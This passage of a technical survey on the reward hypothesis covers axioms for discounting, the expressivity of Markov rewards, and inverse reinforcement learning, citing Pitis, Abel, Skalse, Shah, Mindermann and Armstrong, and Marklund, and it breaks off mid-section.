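The case for varying the discount predates this theorem. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) considers preferences over pairs of a current state and a policy, rather than over completed histories, because histories leave out part of what matters. If an agent risked entering a dangerous region but happened to avoid it, we can't tell from its history how it would have behaved there.

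Pitis adds three axioms to the classical four:

- Policies that produce the same random process from a state are equally good there.
- The agent ranks plans for what to do after an action the same way before and after taking it.
- The influence of the distant future on a policy's value shrinks to zero.

The value of taking action a in state s and following a policy afterwards is then R(s, a) plus Γ(s, a) times the expected value of following that policy from the next state. The factor Γ(s, a) must be positive but can exceed 1, for example when an investment makes later successes more valuable. Bowling and colleagues require discounts to be at most 1, so their theorem excludes such cases.

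Earlier work in economics by Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein ruled out discount factors above 1, because repeating an action with such a factor forever would make utility grow without bound. Pitis replies that endless repetition may be impossible, just as a chess player can't keep making the same opening move. Pitis requires only that the distant future eventually stops mattering under every policy.

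Pitis uses a walk along a cliff to show that a fixed discount can fail. The cliff has a high, a middle and a low path, and the walker can jump down but not climb back up. Staying forever on the high path is worth 50, on the middle path 0 and on the low path 100. Pitis also assigns values to several routes that change level. A model with one state per path and a discount of 0.9 can match the values of the high path and the mixed routes, but the middle path then gets a value of −20 and the low path −30. Every fixed discount below 1 likewise ranks the middle path above the low one, which reverses the intended order.

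A fixed discount can still reproduce the optimum. Pitis proves that, for any γ below 1, exactly one reward function preserves the true value of taking each action and then behaving optimally. Suppose each fetch is worth 1 but multiplies the value of everything later by 0.1, while idling is worth 0 and multiplies later value by 0.9. Always fetching is optimal and is worth about 1.11. With γ = 0.9, the matching rewards are about 0.11 for fetching and 0 for idling.

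| Policy | True value | Value with fixed discount |
|---|---|---|
| Always fetch | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Fetch once, then idle for ever | 1 | 0.11 |
| Idle twice, then always fetch | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The two objectives have the same optimal policy but rank the other two policies in opposite orders. Pitis considers this a serious risk for agents that do not reach the optimum.

### Reward multipliers and plain sums

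Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, derive a similar formula with a single extra axiom, memorylessness. It requires the ranking of two futures to depend on the history before them only through the state where that history ends. Each transition then has a reward and a positive multiplier on the utility of everything that follows.

The goal of fetching at least once violates memorylessness, because a fetch is better than idling at first but makes no difference after an earlier fetch. The goal does satisfy temporal γ-indifference, which allows γ(F) = 0. Bowling and colleagues state that the two axioms are equivalent if γ(t) can be any non-negative number, but their proof covers only positive values, and this goal is a counterexample when γ(t) = 0.

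Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to get a plain sum of rewards. It requires that what came before change neither which of two futures the agent prefers nor how strongly the agent prefers it. We can measure this strength by how much risk the agent would accept elsewhere in a gamble to get the better future. If charging a battery earns 0 but triples the value of later work, and polishing the floor earns 0.5 and has no later effect, the preferences are memoryless but not additive. Charging followed by a job worth 1 totals 3, whereas polishing followed by a job worth 2 totals only 2.5. Any plain sum would give the second sequence the higher total, because both of its steps are better.

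| Condition added to the classical axioms | Utility of t followed by h |
|---|---|
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(final state) − φ(first state) |

Path-obliviousness means that only the start and end of a history matter. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that it fits chess and freestyle swimming but not gymnastics or figure skating, where the way an athlete performs matters too.

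### Goals that violate independence

Adding memory can repair a violation of the fifth axiom, but some goals violate the classical ones. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal that limits an average can violate them. Suppose a robot should deliver as many parcels as possible but cause at most 0.1 breakages on average. A fast route delivers one parcel and causes 0.2 breakages on average. A slow route delivers half a parcel on average and breaks nothing. The slow route is better because the fast one exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot takes its chosen route or stays at home. The fast route now causes 0.1 breakages on average and delivers twice as many parcels as the slow one, so it becomes the better choice, a reversal that the independence axiom forbids.

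Penalties for risk cause a similar problem. In an example that Bowling and colleagues discuss, an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If its objective is the average total minus a large penalty for variance, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and recommend adding past rewards to the state. A Markov reward can then produce the right choice, but it still can't reproduce the full ranking of lotteries. With a penalty of four times the variance, a certain 1 is better than a certain 0, yet a fifty-fifty chance of 1 or 0 is worse than a certain 0, which violates independence.

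The Boltzmann-rational agent from the first section also conflicts with independence. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and a higher β means fewer mistakes. Many learning algorithms combine this rule with a bonus of 1/β times the entropy of the choice, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its probabilities. If two actions are worth 1 each and β = 1, choosing between them is worth 1 + ln 2 (about 1.69). If a coin toss in the environment picked the action instead, the result would be worth only 1.

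Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, resolves the conflict by separating chance from choice. Independence applies only if the agent follows a deterministic plan and all the randomness comes from the environment. The agent's own random choices have to satisfy a different condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, which has two parts:

- The ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values.
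- The probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action became unavailable.

Pitis also requires that better actions have higher probabilities and that improving an action never makes the choice less valuable. When there are at least three actions, an agent meets all these conditions if and only if it follows the Boltzmann rule and includes the entropy bonus in the value of its choices.

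The bonus is therefore the extra value of choosing over having chance decide. A utility function over results can't represent it, because the results can have the same probabilities whether the agent chooses or chance decides. Pitis treats including the bonus as a design decision about whether the agent should value its own ability to choose.

The argument depends heavily on the condition that links an action's probability to the value of keeping it available, which Pitis calls a strong assumption. The condition on ratios is implausible if some actions are near-duplicates. For example, if a language model can give any of ten paraphrases of one answer or a single different answer, all equally good, a Boltzmann policy chooses a paraphrase 91 per cent of the time.

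When some discounts exceed 1, random choice can also leave an agent's value equations without a finite solution. In another of Pitis's examples, a safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.5, while a risky one has a reward of −25 and a discount of 2. The best policy always takes the safe action and has a value of 20. A Boltzmann agent sometimes takes the risky action, and if β is below about 0.38, its value equations have no finite solution. The axiom that the distant future must stop mattering excludes this example, because always taking the risky action would double the weight on the future at every step.

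### Incomparable goals and the designer's preferences

Abel and colleagues object to the reward hypothesis because it requires complete preferences. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, they suggest that happiness and justice may not be comparable, and that a walk on the beach and a breakfast may have no common unit of value. Completeness allows an apple and a banana to be equally good, but not incomparable. Abel and colleagues don't recommend abandoning rewards, but they want researchers to know what they give up when they write a reward function and to stay open to other ways of specifying goals.

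The usual defence is that the axioms apply to what a designer specifies and need not describe human psychology. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge evidence that people violate the classical axioms, but they distinguish expressing a goal from how people behave when pursuing it. In one version of their theorem, the preferences are the designer's and concern what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent can see. Pitis likewise treats dependence on the current state alone as a constraint that designers might impose on agents. He adds that without strong assumptions about the structure of preferences, past experience would be of little use in predicting future behaviour, and learning would be impossible.

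This defence is stronger for some axioms than for others. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Its designer has good reason to avoid cyclical preferences, and can deal with violations of the fifth axiom by adding memory. Completeness is harder to justify this way. If the designer has no view on how much delay is worth a small reduction in risk, an arbitrary exchange rate will give the taxi a complete ordering, but one containing judgements the designer never made. The reward function makes the goal more precise if the designer merely hadn't worked out the answer, but replaces it with a different goal if there was no answer to work out. The theorem doesn't settle the separate dispute over whether rationality requires complete preferences.

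## Rankings of policies and Markov rewards

A designer may know which behaviour is acceptable without having preferences over lotteries of histories. The goal is then a judgement about policies, and we can ask whether any Markov reward agrees with it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues studied this question in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They imagine a designer, Alice, who has to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, using only a reward function. Alice knows the environment, which has finitely many states, and can state the task in one of three ways:

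- a set of acceptable policies, which should all have the same expected return, while every other policy has a lower one;
- a partial ordering of policies, which can leave some pairs unranked;
- a partial ordering of histories of a fixed length.

The policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state. Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of the three ways of stating a task, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. Abel and Ho later restated the theorem as if every finite environment had such a task. That is too strong, because in an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others expresses any set of acceptable policies.

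### Lift one way, stairs the other

Two states are enough for a counterexample. Suppose a robot travels back and forth between a storeroom and an office, making one trip per time step, and is equally likely to start in either room. It can take the lift or the stairs. Its task is to use the lift in one direction, no matter which, and the stairs in the other, so that it inspects both on every round trip.

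The robot changes rooms at every step whatever it chooses, so its chance of being in each room is always one half. If it chooses x in the storeroom and y in the office, its expected return is

V(x, y) = [R(storeroom, x) + R(office, y)] / (2(1 − γ)).

Now add up the returns of the two acceptable policies, and do the same for the two unacceptable ones. Each sum contains all four rewards exactly once, so

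V(lift, stairs) + V(stairs, lift) = V(lift, lift) + V(stairs, stairs).

If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger, so no Markov reward can express the task. Changing the discount factor doesn't help, because the equation holds for every γ. Abel and colleagues show that some tasks remain inexpressible even if Alice can choose the transition probabilities along with the reward.

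Suppose instead that the only unacceptable policy is taking the stairs both ways. If the other three policies had the same return, then by the equation the fourth would have it too. But a reward of 1 for the lift and 0 for the stairs, with γ = 0.9, gives a return of 10 for the lift both ways, 5 for the mixed policies and 0 for the stairs both ways. This satisfies a weaker criterion that Abel and colleagues also consider, in which acceptable policies only have to be better than unacceptable ones. However, it also ranks the lift both ways above the mixed policies, a preference the designer never had.

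A different type of failure involves states the robot never visits. If two policies differ only in what the robot would do in a cellar it never enters, every Markov reward gives them the same return. No reward can then make one policy acceptable and the other not. This failure is less troubling because Pitis's axioms exclude such preferences by design.

The lift-and-stairs task is reasonable, and a Markov reward can express it if the designer adds the previous trip to the state. The reward is then 1 whenever the robot switches between lift and stairs. Bowling and colleagues point out that the 2021 results concern rewards that are Markov in the environment's original states.

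### Occupancy measures

The general reason for these failures is that a Markov reward evaluates only how often a policy makes each transition. The occupancy measure of a policy π records these frequencies, with later steps discounted:

m(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ P(the step at time t goes from s to s′ by action a).

The expected return is the sum of R(s, a, s′) × m(s, a, s′) over all transitions. It is therefore a linear function of the occupancy measure, with the rewards as weights. For the travelling robot with γ = 0.9, the occupancy measures are:

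| Policy | Storeroom, lift | Storeroom, stairs | Office, lift | Office, stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift from storeroom, stairs from office | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Stairs from storeroom, lift from office | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Lift both ways | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Stairs both ways | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The two acceptable rows average 2.5 in every column, as do the two unacceptable rows. Any linear function must therefore give both pairs the same average value. More generally, a Markov reward can place every acceptable deterministic policy above every unacceptable one exactly when no weighted average of the acceptable rows equals a weighted average of the unacceptable ones. Geometrically, each row is a point, and the reward has to separate the two sets of points with a flat boundary.

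Linearity also makes it easy to find a suitable reward when one exists. Abel and colleagues treat the rewards as unknowns in a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the constraints require all of these policies to have equal returns. They also require every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state to have a return lower by at least a margin ε. The program maximises ε. If the maximum is positive, the rewards express the task, and if not, no Markov reward does.

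Checking the neighbours is enough because any suboptimal policy in an MDP can be improved by changing its action in a single state. With ten states and three actions, there are 59,049 deterministic policies, but each has only 20 neighbours. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. But if the rewards must come from a fixed finite list of values, the problem becomes NP-hard, so an algorithm that is fast in every case is very unlikely to exist.

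Abel and colleagues used this algorithm to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the proportion rose as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. They warn that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

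They also tested a designed reward in a textbook example, in which an agent on a grid should reach a goal square and avoid a fire, but slips sideways 35 per cent of the time. Under the two acceptable policies, the agent was very cautious. Next to the fire, it moved at right angles to the intended direction and relied on slips to make progress. A standard learning algorithm soon found one of these policies with the designed reward. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, other policies were optimal, so the algorithm settled on slightly different behaviour.

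Alice's knowledge of the environment matters because a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. If the environments are known, the algorithm can search for a single reward that works in all of them.

### Comparing seventeen formats

Other formats for objectives can express tasks that Markov rewards can't. Subramani and colleagues settled which format can express which for all 289 ordered pairs of their 17 formats, allowing a different reward in each environment. They found three groups of three equally expressive formats:

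| How the group evaluates a policy | Formats in the group |
|---|---|
| Gives each history a score and takes the average | Any function of the history, of its return, or of its returns under several rewards |
| Gives a score to the policy's behaviour as a whole | Any function of the lottery over histories, of the occupancy measure, or of several expected returns |
| Ranks the policy's behaviour as a whole without a score | Any ranking of lotteries, of occupancy measures, or of lists of expected returns |

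A function of the return can do as much as a function of the whole history, even though a return is only one number. The proof uses rewards and a discount factor that give every history a different return. Suppose action a earns 0, action b earns 1 and γ = 0.1. A return of 1.011 then means the agent chose b, a, b, b and afterwards only a. A function of the return can decode the history from these digits and assign it any score.

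This equality has little practical value. To represent the goal "never choose b", the decoding function must give a score of 1 to a return of 0 and a score of 0 to every positive return, however small. The function is discontinuous, and a computer that stores 16 digits can't detect a first b after about the sixteenth step. The discount factor must also be below 1 divided by the number of possible transitions. With ten states and four actions, there can be 400 transitions, which would require a discount factor below 0.0025.

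The equalities in the other two groups need many rewards. For each transition, the construction uses a separate reward that is 1 for that transition and 0 for all others. The expected return under that reward is one entry of the occupancy measure, so the returns together give the whole measure. This takes |S| × |A| × |S| rewards, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, so an environment with 1,000 states and ten actions needs ten million rewards.

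These two equalities also hold only for stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend on the current state alone. The occupancy measure of such a policy determines the probability of each action in every state it visits, and so determines the lottery over histories. This is not true in general once policies can depend on the past. One robot might toss a coin on every trip to choose between lift and stairs. Another might toss a coin only for its first trip and then switch every time. Both have an occupancy measure of 2.5 in all four columns, but the second robot always does its inspection task and the first is certain to break the pattern eventually. A reward with memory can distinguish the two robots, while a ranking of occupancy measures can't. Subramani and colleagues note that their negative results still apply to policies with memory, but several of their positive ones don't.

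The groups can express different goals. Suppose a robot should deliver its parcel with a probability of at least 0.5, and any higher probability is no better. An average of scores can't represent this goal, because if delivery has a higher score than failure, every increase in the probability of delivery raises the average. A function of the expected return can represent it by jumping from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Rankings without scores can also express goals with strict priorities, some of which no assignment of real numbers can represent.

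Subramani and colleagues point out that if only finitely many histories are possible, any complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that can't be produced by averaging scores must violate at least one of two classical axioms, continuity and independence. Someone who accepts both axioms may see little reason to use the more expressive formats. This objection doesn't apply to the lift-and-stairs task, which can be expressed by giving each history a score.

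Subramani and colleagues report that five other formats are mutually incomparable, since each can produce rankings that none of the other four can. The table gives a limitation of each.

| Format | Value of a policy | A ranking it can't produce |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average reward | Average reward per step over an endless history | One route above another when both lead to the same endless loop |
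| Temporal logic | Probability that a statement about the history is true | A strict ranking of three policies whose histories are certain |
| Reward machine | Expected return when rewards can depend on a finite memory | "Never b" above all other policies, with those others equal |
| Regularised reward | Expected return plus a term for the action probabilities in each state | The two lift-and-stairs policies above the other two |
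| Function of expected return | Any function of the expected return under one Markov reward | An even choice among three actions above every other choice |

Regularised rewards fail on the lift-and-stairs task because their extra term also treats each state separately, so the equation between the two sums still holds. A function of the expected return succeeds because it can be nonlinear. The designer can give a reward of 1 for taking the lift from the storeroom or the stairs from the office, and −1 for the other two choices. With γ = 0.9, the acceptable policies have expected returns of 10 and −10, and the unacceptable ones have 0. Taking the absolute value ranks both acceptable policies above the unacceptable ones.

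The last row concerns a robot that chooses once among three actions. For any Markov reward, there is a way to shift probability between the actions without changing the expected return, so some uneven policy must tie with the one that gives each action equal probability. A regularised reward can avoid the tie by adding a bonus for entropy.

Under Subramani and colleagues' definition, average reward and Markov reward can each express something the other can't, so neither is more expressive overall, although Abel and Ho list average reward as the more expressive. For example, a discounted Markov reward can prefer the more pleasant of two routes to the same loop, but average reward can't, because the long-run average ignores everything that happens only finitely often.

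### Several objectives, risk and possibility

The same linearity limits what one reward can express when a designer has several objectives. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that if a single Markov reward reproduces a ranking based on several expected returns, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. A single Markov reward in the same environment therefore can't express any rule for combining objectives that isn't equivalent to a weighted sum.

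For example, suppose a robot has one parcel and two offices want it. The designer judges each policy by the expected deliveries to the office that does worse. Always choosing the east office or always choosing the west office scores 0, but tossing a coin scores 0.5. Under a single reward, the coin toss's return is the average of the other two, so it can't be better than both. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to John Harsanyi's result in economics that if a group's expected utility depends only on its members' expected utilities, it must be a weighted sum of them. Harsanyi's result covers all lotteries over finitely many outcomes, while theirs covers only the lotteries that policies can produce in a given environment.

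Lexicographic priorities have the same problem. Suppose a designer wants to minimise breakages and to consider speed only when breakages are equal. If one breakage counts as much as 1,000 parcels, a policy that delivers one more parcel will still outrank a policy that reduces expected breakages by a millionth. A large enough weight works if there are finitely many policies to compare. But if policies can randomise, their expected breakages can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so every finite weight ranks some pair of policies wrongly. Apart from degenerate cases, Skalse and Abate prove similar results for maximising one reward subject to a minimum level of another, and for ranking policies by how many objectives reach their targets.

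One response is to let utility be a list of numbers instead of a single number. Melvin Hausner showed that dropping the continuity axiom leads to utilities of this kind, which the agent compares one number at a time in order of priority. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend this result to MDPs with memoryless preferences. They identify a simple condition under which preferences need a reward with two components, and characterise rewards with any number of components. Optimal policies for these rewards keep many of the useful properties they have with ordinary rewards, unlike optimal policies for an agent that maximises one reward subject to a constraint on another.

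Markov rewards also can't express some forms of risk aversion unless the state includes past earnings. In expected utility theory, a risk-averse agent has a concave utility function, so each extra unit of payoff is worth less than the last. An agent that maximises the expected square root of its total reward prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. If it has already earned 100, it prefers the gamble, because the possible loss matters less. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all sequences of states and actions the same way, their returns differ only by an affine transformation. So, except in trivial cases, no Markov reward has a return equal to the square root or logarithm of another's.

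Skalse and Abate leave open whether this theorem needs the condition on γ, but γ does need some lower limit. With γ = 0.1, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for three actions rank histories by the first step at which they differ, and so do rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The two rankings are therefore the same, but no affine transformation turns one set of returns into the other. The theorem also concerns all sequences, including those that a particular environment rules out. If each state can be reached by only one history, the state determines the history, so a reward at the end can represent any function of the original return.

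The third class that Skalse and Abate consider is modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a robot might be required to always be able to return to its charger. It doesn't have to go back, but it must avoid places where it would get stuck. If only the cellar door locks behind the robot, a penalty for entering the cellar expresses the task. If someone moves the lock to the attic door, the same reward still penalises entering the cellar, which is now safe, but doesn't penalise entering the attic, where the robot would get stuck.

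Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has a suitable Markov reward in each environment, but that no single reward works in all environments if the task really depends on what is possible. Modal tasks are therefore expressible if the definition of expressivity allows a different reward for each environment. To choose such a reward, the designer would have to find all the traps in advance, although reinforcement learning is often meant to let the agent discover its environment. A modal instruction can also be safer if the designer's information is imperfect. A robot trained in a simulation to avoid accidents may stay close to dangers that the simulation underestimates, whereas one trained to avoid states from which an accident could soon happen would keep a greater distance.

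## Reading a reward function off behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains an agent's behaviour, rather than one that expresses a designer's goal. A machine could use it to learn what people want by watching them. This is difficult because every deterministic policy has a reward function that explains it, and usually a great many.

### A reward function for every policy

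Any deterministic policy is optimal for some reward function. One such function gives the agent a reward of 1 whenever it takes the action that the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it takes any other. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, following the policy forever has a return of 10, which is the maximum, and every departure lowers the return. If the policy depends on the past, the rewards must too, as Armstrong's do.

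The construction needs a small change if the process can end. Suppose a policy switches a machine off on the first step but would keep it running for ever if it missed that chance. Following the policy gives a return of 1, while leaving the machine on at the first step and then following the policy gives −1 + 9 = 8. Rewards of 0 for obeying and −1 for disobeying solve the problem, because following the policy then gives 0, the highest possible return.

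This is consistent with the impossibility results about Markov rewards. Each acceptable lift-and-stairs policy is the best policy under some Markov reward, but no Markov reward ranks both of them above the other two. A random policy, by contrast, is never the only optimal policy under a Markov reward. A coin toss between two actions is optimal only if both actions are equally good, and then always choosing either one is also optimal.

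In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah uses a construction of this kind against a common argument about advanced AI. The argument is that a superintelligent agent would make no mistakes that people could notice, so it would look to us like an expected utility maximiser, and such maximisers are dangerous. Shah replies that every policy maximises some utility function over histories. Even a robot that only twitches maximises one that rewards twitching. The known dangers come from agents that pursue goals, and the coherence theorems don't show that an intelligent agent must pursue goals. Shah leaves open the separate argument that people are likely to build goal-directed agents.

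"Every agent maximises some utility function" is therefore true, but it doesn't help us predict what an agent will do. To write down the trivial reward for a state, we must already know what the agent does there. If someone bricks up the storeroom door, we can use the delivery prize to predict that the parcel robot will call the porter, but we can't write down the trivial reward for that situation until we have seen what the robot does.

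The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't restrict behaviour by themselves, because they leave open what counts as an outcome. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that if outcomes are whole histories, the axioms allow every ordering of them. A narrower choice of outcomes does exclude some behaviour. Suppose a robot prefers delivering its parcel to the office over delivering it to the storeroom, but prefers a gamble between the two over certain delivery to the office. No utility function over the parcel's location fits both preferences, but one over histories can, by assigning extra value to having gambled. For the same reason, a utility function that researchers fit to a language model's choices is informative only if it comes from a restricted class and predicts new choices.

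Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah's conclusion. Goal-directed behaviour here means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The trivial construction satisfies the theorem without such behaviour, so an argument for a push towards it needs some further premise, such as one about what training puts into a model.

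### Simple goals and simple rules

The LessWrong post *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Simplicity is one way to supply a connection. For a robot in a maze with 1,000 junctions and four directions at each, the trivial reward needs a two-bit entry per junction, or 2,000 bits in all. The goal "take the shortest route to junction 417" needs about 10 bits for the number, plus a fixed amount for a program that finds shortest routes. This goal compresses the robot's behaviour if the robot heads for junction 417 from everywhere, but no goal would compress it if the robot's directions were arbitrary.

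The rule "always go north" is short but specifies no destination, so a short description isn't enough by itself to show that a system has a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau et al., 2018) therefore compares describing a system as a device, by a direct rule from inputs to outputs, with describing it as an agent, by the function it optimises. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description given the behaviour.

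In a simplified version of the maze, suppose the two descriptions are equally probable at first. As an agent, the robot is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 junctions as its destination. As a device, it is equally likely to go in any direction at each junction. If its moves at ten different junctions all fit exactly one destination, they have a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the agent description and about 1 in a million under the device description. The odds that the robot is an agent are then about 1,000 to 1. But if we also counted every trivial reward as a possible goal, with the same prior probability as each destination, this advantage would disappear, because there are as many trivial rewards as there are rules.

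The result depends on which goals and rules we include and how probable we think they are beforehand. It concerns only the robot's behaviour, not how the robot arrives at it.

### Rewards that optimal behaviour can't distinguish

Even when the observer knows the environment and knows that the agent is optimal, many reward functions fit the agent's behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any policy. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant leaves the optimal policies unchanged, as does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step.

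Ng, Harada and Russell, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, traced well-known failures of hand-made bonuses to bonuses that lack this form. Suppose a designer adds 0.1 for every step towards an office and nothing for a step back. With γ = 0.99, a robot that paces back and forth forever earns about 5, while one that goes straight to the office for a reward of 1 earns little more than 1. Under potential shaping, stepping back would take away what the robot had gained. They also proved a converse, that any other added reward can change the optimal policy unless we assume more about the environment. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the technique back to work by Porteus in 1975 and report that later researchers extended it to potentials that change over time.

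Skalse and colleagues study how much different kinds of data can reveal about a reward function. They call a reward function partially identifiable if even unlimited data leave a class of candidates that fit equally well. The data are still sufficient for a given purpose if all the remaining candidates lead to the same result. For example, optimal behaviour cannot distinguish between reward functions that have the same optimal policies. This ambiguity is harmless if the observer only wants an optimal policy for the same environment, but not if the observer needs to rank suboptimal policies.

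An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its reward function than an optimal one. A Boltzmann-rational agent makes worse mistakes less often, so the frequency of each mistake shows how bad that mistake is. With β = 5, the parcel robot tries to carry the parcel about 11 times as often as it calls the porter if it has the delivery prize, and about 1,600 times as often if it has the porter penalty. An optimal robot would behave identically under both. Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping and the redistribution of reward between results are the only changes to a reward function that leave a Boltzmann-rational policy the same.

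This result assumes that the observer knows β. Doubling β and halving all rewards leaves the policy unchanged, so an observer who doesn't know β can't tell how large the rewards are. An observer who sees only the agent's histories, rather than its whole policy, also learns nothing about rewards in places the agent can't reach.

### When the environment changes

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching an island. It can take a bridge, which gets it there nine times in ten, or go to a shed for a guaranteed reward of 0.5. Taking the bridge has an expected reward of 0.9, so an observer can't tell from the robot's choice whether it is rewarded for reaching the island or gets 0.9 for stepping onto the bridge, wherever it ends up. If a flood then reduces the bridge's success rate to 0.1 and the robot knows this, it will go to the shed if it is rewarded for reaching the island, but still take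 the bridge if it is rewarded for stepping onto it.

| Reward function | Bridge before flood | Bridge after flood | Shed | Best choice after flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the island | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Shed |
| 0.9 for taking the bridge | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Bridge |

An assistant that has learned the second reward function will keep taking the bridge, and its user will get 0.1 on average instead of 0.5. Other candidates are further off after the flood. A reward of 9 for failing to cross and 0 for crossing also averages 0.9 before the flood, but it averages 8.1 afterwards. A reward of 2 for crossing and −9 for failing goes from 0.9 to −7.9. These examples illustrate the general result of Skalse and colleagues from the first section, that the old environment puts no limit on the average in the new one.

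Watching the robot in both environments can remove the ambiguity. Let x be the reward for crossing and y the reward for failing. If the robot is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, and we know what the shed is worth, we can infer from its choices before the flood that 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9, and from its choices afterwards that 0.1x + 0.9y = 0.1. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0. Skalse and colleagues also suggest that data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity. Requiring rewards to depend only on the state and the action would remove it too, but would exclude the true reward function, which depends on where the robot arrives.

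### Goals and irrationality

So far the observer has known how the agent turns a reward function into behaviour. With people, the observer has to learn this too. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah agreed with the host, Daniel Filan, that to find out what people are trying to do, we need to find out how they are trying to do it. Shah gave the example of hyperbolic discounting, a bias in which people discount the future more than could plausibly be rational.

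*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) models a person as a reward function R and a planner, a procedure that turns reward functions into policies. It shows that an observer who sees only the resulting policy can't separate the two, because very different pairs can produce the same policy.

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
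| R | The person's actual planner, with its biases |
| The trivial reward for the observed policy | A perfectly rational planner |
| −R | The actual planner with the sign of every reward reversed |
| Zero everywhere | A planner that outputs the observed policy whatever the reward |

Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because all four pairs can match the person's behaviour in each environment. This differs from the bridge problem, where the observer knew the planner.

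When the planner is unknown, preferring simpler pairs doesn't help us find the right goal either. Describing the pair with −R takes only two more minus signs than describing the true one. The pairs with a trivial or zero reward need a description of the policy and a few extra lines. But we can calculate the policy from the true planner and reward function, so its shortest description can't be much longer than theirs. All three false pairs are therefore nearly as simple as the true one, or simpler. In the maze, we could use simplicity to identify a goal because we assumed that an agent takes the shortest route.

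The errors can be as large as possible, because an assistant that maximises −R does the worst it can by the person's own standards. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which no amount of observation can supply. For instance, assuming that people seldom choose what they most dislike would exclude −R.

### Ends and means

An observer can also misread people who plan perfectly. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables better, or may dislike them and eat them for their health. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines what happens when a learned reward function mixes terminal goals, which people pursue for their own sake, with instrumental goals, which they pursue as a means to something else.

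The main example has three states, which we can picture as an athlete training, racing and recovering. Each step of training has a reward of −1, and a race has a reward of 100. The athlete must train for at least one step before each race, but can train for as long as they like. Recovery follows each race, has a reward of 0 and lasts 100 steps on average. The best policy is to train for one step, race, recover and repeat, which yields 99 every 102 steps on average, or about 0.97 per step. The worst is to train for ever, which yields −1 per step.

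Training has a low reward but a high value, because it leads directly to a race. Suppose a learned reward function is 97 per cent true reward and 3 per cent value.

| State | True reward | Value relative to recovery | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Race | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

Under the learned reward, an agent that trains forever gets 1.9 per step, while one that cycles through training, racing and recovering gets only 1.0. An agent that optimises the learned reward therefore never races, which is the worst policy under the true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however small, has this effect if the prize is large enough and the recovery long enough. Potential shaping with the same values would do no harm because it rewards the agent for changes in value, whereas the learned reward gives the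 agent the value again at every step it stays in the same state.

A standard way of learning rewards can produce this mixture, or worse. People compare short stretches of behaviour, and the method assumes that they judge each stretch by its total reward. Marklund and colleagues assume that people also count the value of the state in which the stretch ends. Under that assumption, if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons together connect all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. Longer stretches give a mixture of reward and value.

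The theorem about slight mixing covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and the agent can easily stay in states with high value but low reward.

### Recovering a model of the world

Behaviour reveals much more if the observer chooses the agent's goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent determines the approximate transition probabilities of its environment. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

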